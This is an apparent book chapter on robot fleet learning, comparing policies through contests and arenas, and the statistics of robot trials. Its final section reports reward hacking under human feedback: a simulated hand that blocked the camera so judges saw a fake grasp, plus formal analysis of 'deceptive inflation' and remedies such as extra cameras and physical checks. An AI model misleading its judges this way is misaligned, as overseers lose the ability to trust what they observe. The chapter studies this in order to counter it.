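A fleet can learn faster than a single robot if all its members contribute to the same policy. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 16 two-armed AgiBot robots. One policy had to learn eight tasks. Four involved restocking and tidying shop shelves, a freezer and a cooler. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which took three to five minutes each.

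#### Learning from the existing store

The policy first learned to imitate 337 hours of demonstrations. It then trained with offline reinforcement learning on 652.5 hours of recordings. These included the same demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by older policies, and 188 hours of "play", in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. About a third of the recordings showed failures.

The only reward is 1 for completing the task. A network estimates the value of a situation by predicting the distribution of values for the actions recorded there, then taking a point partway up that distribution. If five recorded actions have values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the 60% point is 0.5 and the 90% point is 0.9. A higher point gives more weight to rare successes, but the estimate still depends only on recorded actions, which guards against overrating untried ones.

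The chosen point also depends on how certain the network is:

$$\tau=\tau_0-0.3\,H,$$

where $H$ runs from 0, when the network puts all the probability on one value, to 1, when it spreads the probability evenly. Wang and colleagues set $\tau_0$ to 0.6 for offline training and 0.9 once the robots were at work, and kept $\tau$ within fixed limits. The estimate is therefore more cautious when the outcomes are unclear.

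A critic scores individual actions. Training moves the policy towards

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{imitation}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

which favours actions with a high value $Q$ but keeps the policy close to the one that learned from demonstrations. A smaller $\lambda$ gives the critic more influence. Like $\pi^*_{0.6}$, this policy builds its movements by gradually refining random noise, and tracing the critic's score back through every refinement is slow and unstable. The training method gives each refinement its own target instead. Unlike RECAP's tags, the critic can also indicate how to change an action to improve it.

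#### Learning from the fleet

The robots then worked for four hours, producing about 60 robot-hours of experience. Operators took over when necessary, and the system stored their corrections as ordinary experience, without RECAP's automatic positive tag. A central computer drew half of each training batch from the old recordings and half from the new ones. It sent an updated policy to the fleet after every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a new recording typically took 41 seconds to reach the computer, and an updated policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

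| Method | Shop tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, offline stage only | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| *Learning while Deploying*, both stages | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The average score over all eight tasks rose from 0.76 after imitation to 0.88 after offline training and 0.95 after the four hours of work. The gain on long tasks depended heavily on predicting a distribution of values. When the researchers used a single number instead, the final score on those tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.78.

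The comparison with other methods is less exact. HG-DAgger had as much robot time as the online stage, while RECAP had twice as much but no takeovers during it. Neither method used the play data. The researchers measured success and speed, so the results also don't show how much human attention each gain required.

Wang and colleagues describe the final average as a 95% success rate, but on the long tasks, human judges gave each stage 1 point for a clean success, 0.5 for a small flaw or one retry, and 0 for failure. A score of 0.91 could mean that the robot finishes every attempt with a few flaws. But if each of seven stages had an independent 91% chance of clean success and otherwise failed, the robot would complete all seven in only 52% of attempts.

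### Ninety-six robots without corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, from October 2026, collected human corrections only in its first stage. In that stage, up to 16 robots learned five tasks using a version of HG-DAgger, with a separate policy for each task.

#### Filtering hesitant corrections

A person who has just taken control may hesitate or jerk the arm, so the researchers left the start of each takeover out of the training examples. They used only sequences in which the person supplied all 30 actions, about one second of movement. Sirius, by contrast, discards the robot's actions before a takeover.

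A second filter ignored the examples in each batch that the policy predicted worst. This limits the influence of erratic movements but may also remove good ones, since the policy may poorly predict an unusual recovery because it is what the policy most needs to learn. The researchers warn that a large prediction error doesn't prove that a correction was wrong. They tested individual components only in the second stage, so the effect of either filter is unknown.

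More robots with human corrections didn't always produce a better policy. On stool assembly, the success rate was 80% with four robots, 80% with eight and 63% with 16. Perhaps the operators couldn't monitor the larger fleet closely enough, but the experiment didn't test this.

#### Using failures to choose what to practise

In the second stage, people only judged whether each attempt succeeded and reset the scene. The policy learned from its own successes:

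1. When an attempt fails, a computer takes up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end.
2. It searches successful attempts by any robot for similar camera images and joint positions, allowing for differences in speed.
3. It selects the ten best matches and includes an extra second on either side of each.
4. The policy trains more often on the actions in these stretches.

For example, if robots keep knocking over the lid of a phone box, the policy trains more on successful lid placements and never copies the failed actions. With 16 robots packing phones, this method succeeded in 86.7% of tests, compared with 64.2% for sampling successful actions at random.

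The researchers tested each policy 120 times on two robots that hadn't supplied any training data. Phone packing started at 79.2% after the first stage.

| Robots in second stage | Success at phone packing |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

With four or eight robots, the second stage made the policy worse, perhaps because the store contained too few successful examples to cover the different failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets produced more data. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 96 robots learn more than 16 robots that work six times as long.

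Human operators steering the same robots packed the phone successfully in 75% of attempts, but individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%. The performance of a method that copies operators would therefore depend greatly on which operator it copied.

The fleet still needed a lot of human work. It completed about 24 attempts a minute, and each needed a verdict and a reset. If the verdict and reset together took one person 45 seconds, the fleet would keep 18 people busy. Excluding the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at a time. Faults accounted for 1.3% of robot time, so most of the idle time came from other pauses, such as resets.

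### Removing one person's influence

When many people correct a shared policy, one of them may later withdraw consent or turn out to have taught it something harmful. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) examined whether that person's influence can be removed, leaving the policy that would exist if the person had never taken part. Deleting the person's data may not achieve this, because the other people corrected a robot whose behaviour that person had already changed.

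Pathak and Krishna used two simulated tasks, carrying an object through a gap in a wall and placing an object on a shelf with a three-jointed arm. Programs with fixed preferences played the users. In the first task, user A wanted the robot to use the lower gap, while B and C preferred the upper one. Each user supervised four sessions of ten attempts, and the policy trained after every session. Because the users were programs, the researchers could rerun the whole history without one of them and compare the result with two methods of removal:

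- Retraining deletes the person's corrections, mixes the rest together and trains a new policy in one pass.
- Replay repeats the original training sessions in order, leaving out the person's sessions.

#### When people take full control

With takeovers, replay came as close to the goal as random variation in training allowed, but retraining didn't. To test whether this was because later users reacted to what earlier users had taught, the researchers ran a version in which everyone corrected the original, unchanged robot. In the wall task, retraining still missed the goal by 1.30 times the normal variation between training runs. With the arm, the error fell by only 26%. Later users' reactions were therefore not the main problem.

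Retraining mainly failed because it lost the order of the sessions. In the original training, half of each batch came from the latest session, so recent corrections strongly influenced the final policy. Mixing the data from all sessions removed this effect and moved the robot towards the preferences of whichever user came first in each round. Replaying the sessions in a random order also made the result worse.

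#### When people only nudge

Later users' reactions mattered more when people adjusted the robot's movement without taking full control. The recorded action is then a mixture:

$$a=(1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{robot}}+\alpha\,a_{\text{person}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the nudge. Suppose A has taught the robot to move towards the lower gap at a speed of 10, and B wants it to move towards the upper gap at the same speed. With $\alpha=0.3$, the recorded action is a speed of 7 − 3 = 4 towards the lower gap. Deleting A's data leaves this action in the store under B's name, where it still teaches the robot A's preference.

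For nudges of 20–60%, even replay couldn't reach the goal. The researchers also rebuilt the corrections from each user's true preferences, which a real operator wouldn't know. With nudges of up to 30%, this removed 43–64% of the error in the robot's preferences, but its individual actions came hardly any closer to the goal. The removed user had also affected which situations the other users saw, and the log had no corrections for the situations they would otherwise have seen.

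#### Habits that persist

In one test, excluding a harmful user from further training did not fully remove the habit they had taught the robot, because training kept reusing their old corrections. The user had raised the robot's use of one gap by 66 percentage points, and an excess of 10 points remained after eight more rounds with people who all preferred the other gap. Deleting the harmful user's corrections from the store reduced the excess to 1 point. When the remaining users noticed only 40% of unwanted behaviour, slightly more of the habit seemed to remain, although the difference could have been due to chance.

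Identifying the person responsible can also be difficult. When one of three users was clearly harmful, removing each in turn by replay identified that user in 85–95% of runs. When six users had random preferences, the same method's ranking of their influence correlated only weakly with the true order (a rank correlation of 0.25 with takeovers). Counting each user's corrections did about as well.

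These effects were small compared with the variation between training runs, and real people are less consistent than programs. Pathak and Krishna recommend logging the order of updates and the random seeds so that an operator can repeat the training exactly. The log is a privacy risk, so the operator would have to delete the removed person's entries after the replay, along with every saved policy trained on them.

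Fleet learning would probably make it harder to remove what one person taught. RECAP mixes all its data and restarts training each round, so the order of training should matter less. But RECAP, *Learning while Deploying* and *Learning from Fleet Experience* also train on the robots' own attempts. If someone taught a robot to grip a box by its lid, traces of that lesson would appear in thousands of later recordings, none of them labelled with that person's name.

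## Comparing finished policies: Minecraft contests and robot arenas

Each round of training produces a new policy, and someone has to decide whether it is better than the old one and good enough to use. Success rates from different laboratories are a poor guide because researchers define success differently. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of these, 98 define success, each differently. One paper requires the hand to hold an object above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepts half a second in simulation. Only 70 papers report how many trials they used to calculate a success rate.

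Comparing policies directly on the same tasks avoids this problem. It also works for tasks that nobody can define precisely, as long as judges can recognise a better attempt.

### The BASALT contests

MineRL BASALT was a contest for agents that play the building game Minecraft. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe its first year. The organisers supplied recordings of people playing and four tasks stated only in words:

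- Find a cave.
- Build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it.
- Pen at least two animals of the same kind beside a village house, without harming the village.
- Build a new house in the style of the village and give a brief tour of it.

Contestants could use any method. Before awarding prizes, the organisers retrained the leading agents from the contestants' code, with at most four days of computing and ten hours of human feedback.

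Judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world and chose the better agent. A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores for ranking the agents. It estimates each agent's skill and tracks the uncertainty of that estimate. Beating a strong agent raises the estimate more than beating a weak one, and the uncertainty shrinks as more comparisons are added.

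The organisers then rescaled each agent's rating $x$ on each task so that they could average the four:

$$\hat{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,1)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the agents' ratings on that task and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. The 1 stops tiny differences from deciding the contest. Suppose all the agents build equally bad houses and $\sigma$ is only 0.1. An agent with a rating 0.1 above the mean would get a score of 1 from ordinary rescaling, but gets 0.1 from this formula.

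The top three teams in 2021 averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the fourth averaged 0.05. Shah and colleagues say that a second evaluation could well have ranked the top three differently. The winner, KAIROS, came first because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task. It was below average at finding caves and building houses.

In 2021, judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. For 2022, the organisers recruited a larger pool of judges online, tested their knowledge of Minecraft and required a written reason for every verdict (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). They threw out 417 answers, many with copied or irrelevant reasons, and kept 3,049 from 65 people. Draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task. The agents had also changed, so it is unclear how much the new procedure contributed.

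### Scripts beat reward models

These are some of the scores from 2022, when the organisers also recorded two expert players:

| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
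| voggite (third) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Behavioural cloning | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp divided each task into parts that a person could program and parts that needed learning. A pretrained network, adapted with the contest's demonstrations, moved the agent around. Image recognisers detected caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground, and hand-coded scripts then built the pillars, walls and door of the house. KAIROS had won the year before with a similar mixture of programmed and learned parts.

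UniTeam's agent searched the demonstrations for the situation most like its current one and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps. The voggite team improved behavioural cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying the water bucket.

The contest was meant to encourage learning from human feedback, but reward models did poorly. NotYourRL, which came third in 2021, trained one on pairs of video clips. To save time, the team used a program to label the better clip in each pair. It ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's above random actions, and later moments above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but skilled play is easy to tell from an agent's poor play, and the difference reveals little about how to do a task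 such as building a waterfall. Training on the model's rewards didn't visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

Two teams in 2022 that worked on learning rewards from human preferences scored −0.36 and −0.38, slightly below plain behavioural cloning. The contest's advisers still gave both teams research prizes. The low scores are weak evidence against the approach, because the contest allowed so little training and feedback. DeepMind's playhouse agents improved with a reward model, but raters had supplied millions of marks.

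Both experts scored far higher than every agent. GoUp came closest to them on the waterfall task. The scores are relative to the other contestants, so they don't show that GoUp was a third as good as a person, and they can't show whether agents improved between 2021 and 2022.

### Reusing the verdicts

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) note in *BEDD* that no agent had matched human players after the two contests, but this describes agents from 2022. To place a later agent on the same scale, researchers have to record it in the same test worlds and ask people to compare the recordings with the old videos.

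BEDD, a public data set, contains what they need. It has 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, 361 hours in all, with every key press and mouse movement. It also has the 3,049 comparisons from 2022, which cover 17 players, including the two experts and the random agent. Judges answered further questions, such as which player seemed more human, and gave 27,905 answers altogether. Each comparison took a judge more than five minutes on average, so reusing the old ones saves considerable time.

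BEDD counts 95% of the demonstrations as successful, but this only means that the player ended the episode before dying or running out of time, so someone who stopped in front of an ugly waterfall also counts as successful.

### RoboArena

Real robots rarely allow the exact restarts that DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite relied on in the playhouse. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, require matching conditions only within each pair of attempts. Seven academic institutions, all with the same type of robot arm, compared seven policies designed for general use:

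1. A central server picks two policies at random and connects the evaluator to them without naming them.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and makes up a task.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy. The evaluator restores the scene, and the robot tries again with the other.
4. The evaluator gives each attempt a progress score from 0 to 100, says which policy they prefer, and explains why.

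Atreya and colleagues call these trials double-blind. Evaluators don't know which policy is which, so they can't favour one from their own laboratory. In 11% of comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores, often because both policies got equally far but one moved more decisively. In one case, both policies nearly closed a drawer, but plastic food diverted one of them on the way.

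#### From preferences to a ranking

The Bradley-Terry formula, which the playhouse project used to compare moments in an episode, can also compare policies. It assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators invent their own tasks. If a task is far too hard for both policies, the result is weak evidence of which is better.

Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into groups of differing difficulty. Policy $A$ wins if it can do the task and $B$ can't:

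$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_t \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as before, $\theta$ is a policy's overall ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of task group $t$, and $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in that group. The offset $\psi$ accounts for a policy being unusually good or bad at one group of tasks. An algorithm estimates $\theta$, $\tau$, $\nu$ and $\psi$ from the preferences alone.

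Suppose $A$ has an ability of 1, $B$ has an ability of 0, and the offsets are zero. On a task of difficulty 0, $A$ succeeds 73% of the time and $B$ 50%, and exactly one of them succeeds in half of all comparisons. On a task of difficulty 4, $A$ succeeds 4.7% of the time and $B$ 1.8%, and exactly one succeeds in only 6% of comparisons. In a plain Bradley-Terry model, the many near-ties on hard tasks would count as evidence that the policies are equally good.

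With the default of 60 groups, this extra detail gives seven policies 420 offsets, which had to be estimated from only 612 comparisons. The algorithm therefore penalises large offsets.

#### Agreement with other tests

To get a reference ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, which brought the total to 4,284 attempts. RoboArena's rankings agreed with this reference much better than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for RoboArena to match the reference well.

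The setup of the comparison favours RoboArena, however, because its reference ranking came from the same evaluators, scenes and tasks as its comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. The result supports testing general policies on varied tasks. It is weaker evidence that preferences are the better measure, partly because averaging the progress scores also gave a good ranking.

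RoboArena can't easily isolate the effect of a single change, such as a new camera angle, because evaluators vary everything at once. Atreya and colleagues also haven't tested what happens if an evaluator deliberately gives false answers.

#### Five policies in a tie

A complete ranking can look more certain than it is. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later version of the RoboArena data with 5,106 attempts. The average progress of the seven policies was 45.9%, 43.0%, 42.8%, 41.9%, 40.3%, 35.0% and 5.1%. The method could not separate the top five policies, even with a 10% chance of any error in the ranking allowed.

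The Bradley-Terry methods ranked all seven policies anyway. When Badithela and colleagues used 2,450 attempts instead of 5,106, the order of the top five changed, and the version that accounts for task difficulty put a different policy first.

A policy can rank first and still not be good enough to use. The leading policy got less than halfway through its tasks on average. It picked things up and put them down fairly reliably but was poor with tools, and it moved when an evaluator told it to do nothing.

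### How many trials are enough?

Robot researchers commonly run somewhere between 10 and 60 trials per policy. Suppose a new policy succeeds in eight of ten trials and the old one in six. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true success rates that fit an observed rate $\hat{p}$ in $n$ trials:

$$\frac{\hat{p}+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

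with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. Eight successes in ten give a range of 49% to 94%, and six in ten give 31% to 83%. The old policy could easily be the better one. If both policies actually succeed 70% of the time, their results will differ by at least two successes in 46% of such tests.

With 50 trials each, an equally large gap (40 successes against 30) would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more trials. Researchers need about 290 trials per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 70% to 80%.

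Deciding whether a policy is safe enough to use can take longer still. If the true failure rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-f)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is $0.99^{300}\approx 5\%$, so 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. At three minutes per trial, those trials take 15 hours. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, or 150 hours, and any failure along the way means more trials are needed.

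These calculations assume fair trials. An evaluator who knows which policy is new may place the objects more conveniently for it or judge its near misses more generously, so it is better to run the trials blind. If one policy has all its trials in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the light or a worn gripper pad can look like a difference between policies. Running the trials in random order spreads such effects over both policies.

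### Stopping early

An ordinary statistical test produces more false discoveries when evaluators use the results so far to decide when to stop. They might skip the last 35 of 50 planned trials because the new policy is clearly ahead after 15, or add more because the result is unclear after 50. Each look at the data is another chance to mistake luck for improvement. Someone who applies a test with a 5% error rate after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first positive result, can be wrong nearly 20% of the time.

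Sequential tests allow researchers to check results repeatedly as trials accumulate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called STEP for trials that end in success or failure. Users first choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable error rate. A computer then spreads the permitted error over the trials and calculates in advance which scores justify stopping.

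In a test of towel folding, a policy saved early in training succeeded in 56% of 50 trials, and a later version in 92%. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 trials of each. A policy for wiping up spills succeeded 80% of the time with familiar objects and 28% with unfamiliar ones, and STEP would have needed eight trials of each to reach a decision. But when two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials each, STEP did not establish which was better, although the percentages alone could have been reported as an eight-point improvement.

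#### Partial credit

A trial that ends in failure can still be informative. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed N-SCORE, a sequential test that uses progress scores between 0 and 1. It starts with an evidence score of $X=1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

$$X\leftarrow X\,\bigl[1+\xi\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})\bigr],$$

where $r$ is the progress that each policy made, and $\xi$ sets how strongly one pair counts. The method can adjust $\xi$ as it goes, but only before seeing the next result. For an error rate of 5%, the test declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20.

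With $\xi=0.5$, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies $X$ by 1.5, and the reverse result halves it. Eight clear wins without a loss bring $X$ to 25.6, above the required 20. If both policies fail but the new one completes 90% of the task and the old one 40%, $X$ rises by a quarter. The test is sound because, if the new policy is no better, $X$ doesn't grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

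Snyder and colleagues applied the method to data from the Toyota Research Institute, which had run 50 hardware trials per policy on each of five tasks. The institute wanted to know whether a policy trained first on many tasks did better than one trained from scratch on a single task.

| Way of testing | Trials needed | Tasks decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 50 trials per policy and task | 500 | – |
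| STEP, success or failure | 376 | 2 of 5 |
| N-SCORE, partial credit | 286 | 4 of 5 |

In simulation, partial credit reduced the number of trials by 70%, from 2,000 to 598.

A faster decision is useful only if the progress score measures what matters. A policy that always completes 90% of a task but never finishes it has an average score of 0.9. A policy that finishes 80% of the time and makes no progress otherwise scores only 0.8, but most people would rather use it at home.

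### Choosing from stored data

Training produces many saved versions of a policy, and testing each one on a robot is rarely practical. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that success rates could change a lot between one saved version and the next. They also found that choosing the version with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, as researchers do in most machine learning, gave worse results than testing every version.

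As in the playhouse, the average prediction error over every recorded step barely changes when a policy makes a mistake at the one moment that matters. It also leaves out the unfamiliar situations that a policy's own mistakes lead to. In the towel experiment, the later policy's prediction error was only 16% lower than the earlier one's, but its failure rate was 8%, compared with 44% for the earlier policy.

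Testing every saved version and reporting the best result tends to overstate that version's success rate. Mandlekar and colleagues tested up to 40 saved versions per training run in simulation, with 50 attempts each, and reported the highest success rate. If all 40 versions had a true success rate of 70%, the best result would still average about 83% through luck alone. Part of the apparent loss from choosing a version by prediction error may therefore be due to luck in the highest rate, which they used for comparison. A fresh set of trials for the chosen version would remove this bias.

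#### Predicting human ratings

Off-policy evaluation uses attempts made by other policies to estimate how well a new policy would do. A common method gives more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. Suppose the old policy picked up shirts by the shoulders 40% of the time and by the hem 60%, and people gave those attempts average ratings of 9 and 6. If the new policy would use the shoulders 80% of the time, each shoulder attempt gets a weight of 0.8/0.4 = 2 and each hem attempt 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. The new policy's estimated rating is then 8.4, compared with the old policy's average of 7.2.

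The weights multiply over many steps. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, that attempt gets a weight of about 9,100 and outweighs the rest of the data. Rewards for individual steps reduce this problem, because a reward at the fifth step is weighted by only the first five factors, which multiply to about 2.5. But people usually give a single rating at the end, which is weighted by all 50.

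Gao, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback*, therefore train a network to divide the final rating $G$ among the steps, so that

$$\sum_t \gamma^t\,\hat{r}_t = G,$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the reconstructed reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Many divisions satisfy this equation, so training also favours similar rewards in similar situations. The method predicted people's ratings better than existing ones in tests with brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and with tutoring software for students. Like other offline methods, it can't reliably judge actions that no recording shows.

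A newer approach is to run the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts what the robot's cameras would show after each action. How well this predicts real results varies widely. For the six best RoboArena policies, Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between a world model's scores and the real results. The correlation was 0.89 for a single towel-folding task, after further training on recordings of robot play.

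Their ranking method uses such predictions only to decide how to divide the permitted error among the comparisons. A bad prediction can therefore waste trials but can't make the final ranking less trustworthy. A good prediction had only a small benefit, reducing the number of real trials on the towel task from 204 to 195.

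## When behaviour only looks right to the judge

More trials reduce the effect of luck on a comparison, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes such a mistake. A simulated robot hand was learning to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video from a single viewpoint. The hand learned to block the camera's view of the object instead of grasping it, and on the video this looked like a grasp.

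### Learning from short clips

The training method comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It is meant for tasks that people can recognise when they see them done but can't easily demonstrate or score. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
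2. A person compares pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say that they can't compare them.
3. A computer trains the reward model on all the answers so far.

The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an allowance for human error. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

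$$P(1\succ 2)=0.9\,\sigma(R_1-R_2)+0.05 .$$

This assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. A lead of 2 gives a probability of 84%, and no lead, however large, gives more than 95%, so one careless click can't distort the model much. But the allowance covers only random slips, not a mistake that every judge makes in the same situation.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 of their answers were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

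### When the questions stop early

People are normally asked to make comparisons throughout training, at a falling rate. Christiano and colleagues also tested reward models trained only on comparisons collected at the start, and the resulting policies did poorly. In the video game *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

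The failure arose because the policy changed during training while the reward model didn't. The judge's answers were not the cause, since they came from a program with access to the true score. Clips from early in training probably show many missed balls and few winning shots, so a reward model trained on them can learn to penalise misses without learning to reward scoring. The reward delusions of DeepMind's robot arm had a similar cause, and new judgements of its current behaviour corrected them.

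New judgements wouldn't have corrected this behaviour, because each new clip of the hand covering the object would again have looked like a successful grasp to the judge.

### Three faults with different remedies

A policy can earn rewards for bad behaviour in three ways:

- The judge can't see the relevant fact. Christiano and colleagues met this problem in advance. The standard robotics tasks penalise large torques in the joints, and they removed the penalty because a person can't see torque on video.
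- The judge can see the fact but lacks the time or skill to use it. In the game *Q\*bert*, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite studies in which language models led people with limited time or expertise to overrate their work. The short-sighted marks in the playhouse also belong here.
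- The judge is right, but the reward model generalises badly, as in *Pong*.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by having the same clips judged again. If the verdict changes when the judge also sees the simulator's record of contacts, the video left out something the judge needed. If extra time or training alone changes it, the judge was rushed or inexperienced. If the original verdict was correct but the reward model's output doesn't match it, the model needs more data.

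The hand misled its judges mainly because a flat image from one side contains little information about depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results in machine learning, also blame the single viewpoint. But OpenAI didn't report how many judgements were wrong, and a more practised judge might have noticed that the object never moved with the hand.

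### The best-looking policy and the best policy

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what preference learning does when the judge sees only part of what happens. Let $G$ be the true value of an attempt and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the judge expects after watching it. The judge's overestimate and underestimate are

$$E^+=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}-G),\qquad E^-=\max(0,\;G-G_{\text{obs}}).$$

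Two failures follow, both defined by comparison with the best possible policy:

- Deceptive inflation means that a policy looks better than the best one and has a larger average overestimate.
- Overjustification means that a policy has a smaller average underestimate but is actually worse. It gives up real value to make its good work visible.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

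Suppose a hand can do three things with a ball. It can grasp the ball from the front, which hides the ball from the camera and works 90% of the time. When this fails, the ball rolls into view. It can grasp the ball from the side in full view, which works 70% of the time. Or it can cover the ball without grasping it. The reward is 1 if the hand holds the ball and 0 otherwise. When only the back of the hand is visible, a trusting judge thinks there is an 80% chance that it holds the ball, and a sceptical judge thinks there is a 50% chance.

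| Behaviour | True value | Trusting judge | Sceptical judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp from the front | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Grasp from the side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cover the ball | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

With the trusting judge, covering the ball has the best record although it never works, which is called deceptive inflation. With the sceptical judge, training favours the side grasp, which is less reliable but easy to see, and this is called overjustification. The front grasp doesn't look best at any level of trust, because covering the ball looks the same and never produces a visible failure. Telling judges to be more suspicious therefore only replaces deceptive inflation with overjustification.

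Lang and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that a given situation always looks the same to the judge and that the number of comparisons is unlimited. If the policy that looks best to the judge isn't the best, and the best policy doesn't look equally good, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

### More cameras

In the example, a second camera at the side would let the judge rate all three behaviours correctly. Developers use this remedy. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents write the success checks for real robots, and the check for inserting a zip tie uses two camera views to avoid false positives.

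There is little evidence of how much extra camera views help. *MVR* (2026) adds rewards computed from videos taken from several angles. On a simulated humanoid task with heavy occlusion, this raised the score from 602 to 956, but the comparison policy had no video rewards, so the gain may not come from the number of views. Adding a wrist camera helped with some contact tasks, such as unplugging a peg, but average success over ten tasks was 51% with it and 54% without. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports results for success detection from one view and from several, but the two tests use different examples, so the results can't be compared.

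More cameras help reveal what a single view hides, but they also give the judge more to watch. A hurried judge may do no better with three videos than with one.

### Physical checks

Another remedy is to measure the outcome directly. To check pin insertion, *ENPIRE* combines visual alignment with gripper height and an estimate of force. A hand that merely blocks the camera would fail such a check.

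Physical checks can be wrong too. In *RoMA* (2026), software builds simulated tasks and checks based on positions, contacts, speeds and whether the gripper has let go. Each check has to reject the starting state, accept a finished example and reject any failed examples supplied, such as a half-completed task. A fifth of the environments needed revision after a report of a faulty check. About 14% of the accepted environments had no failed example, so nothing tested whether their checks would reject a near miss.

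A sensible rule can also penalise good behaviour. In *CriticHack*'s drawer experiments, a robot learned to open the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved, but this failed because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

### Modelling what the judge believes

If the judge can't be given a better view, a computer could try to interpret the feedback according to what the judge believed. In Lang and Forré's robot hand example, if the judge approved because they believed the hand was holding the ball, the approval should count in favour of holding the ball, not what the hand actually did. The agent also has to be able to tell whether it is holding the ball.

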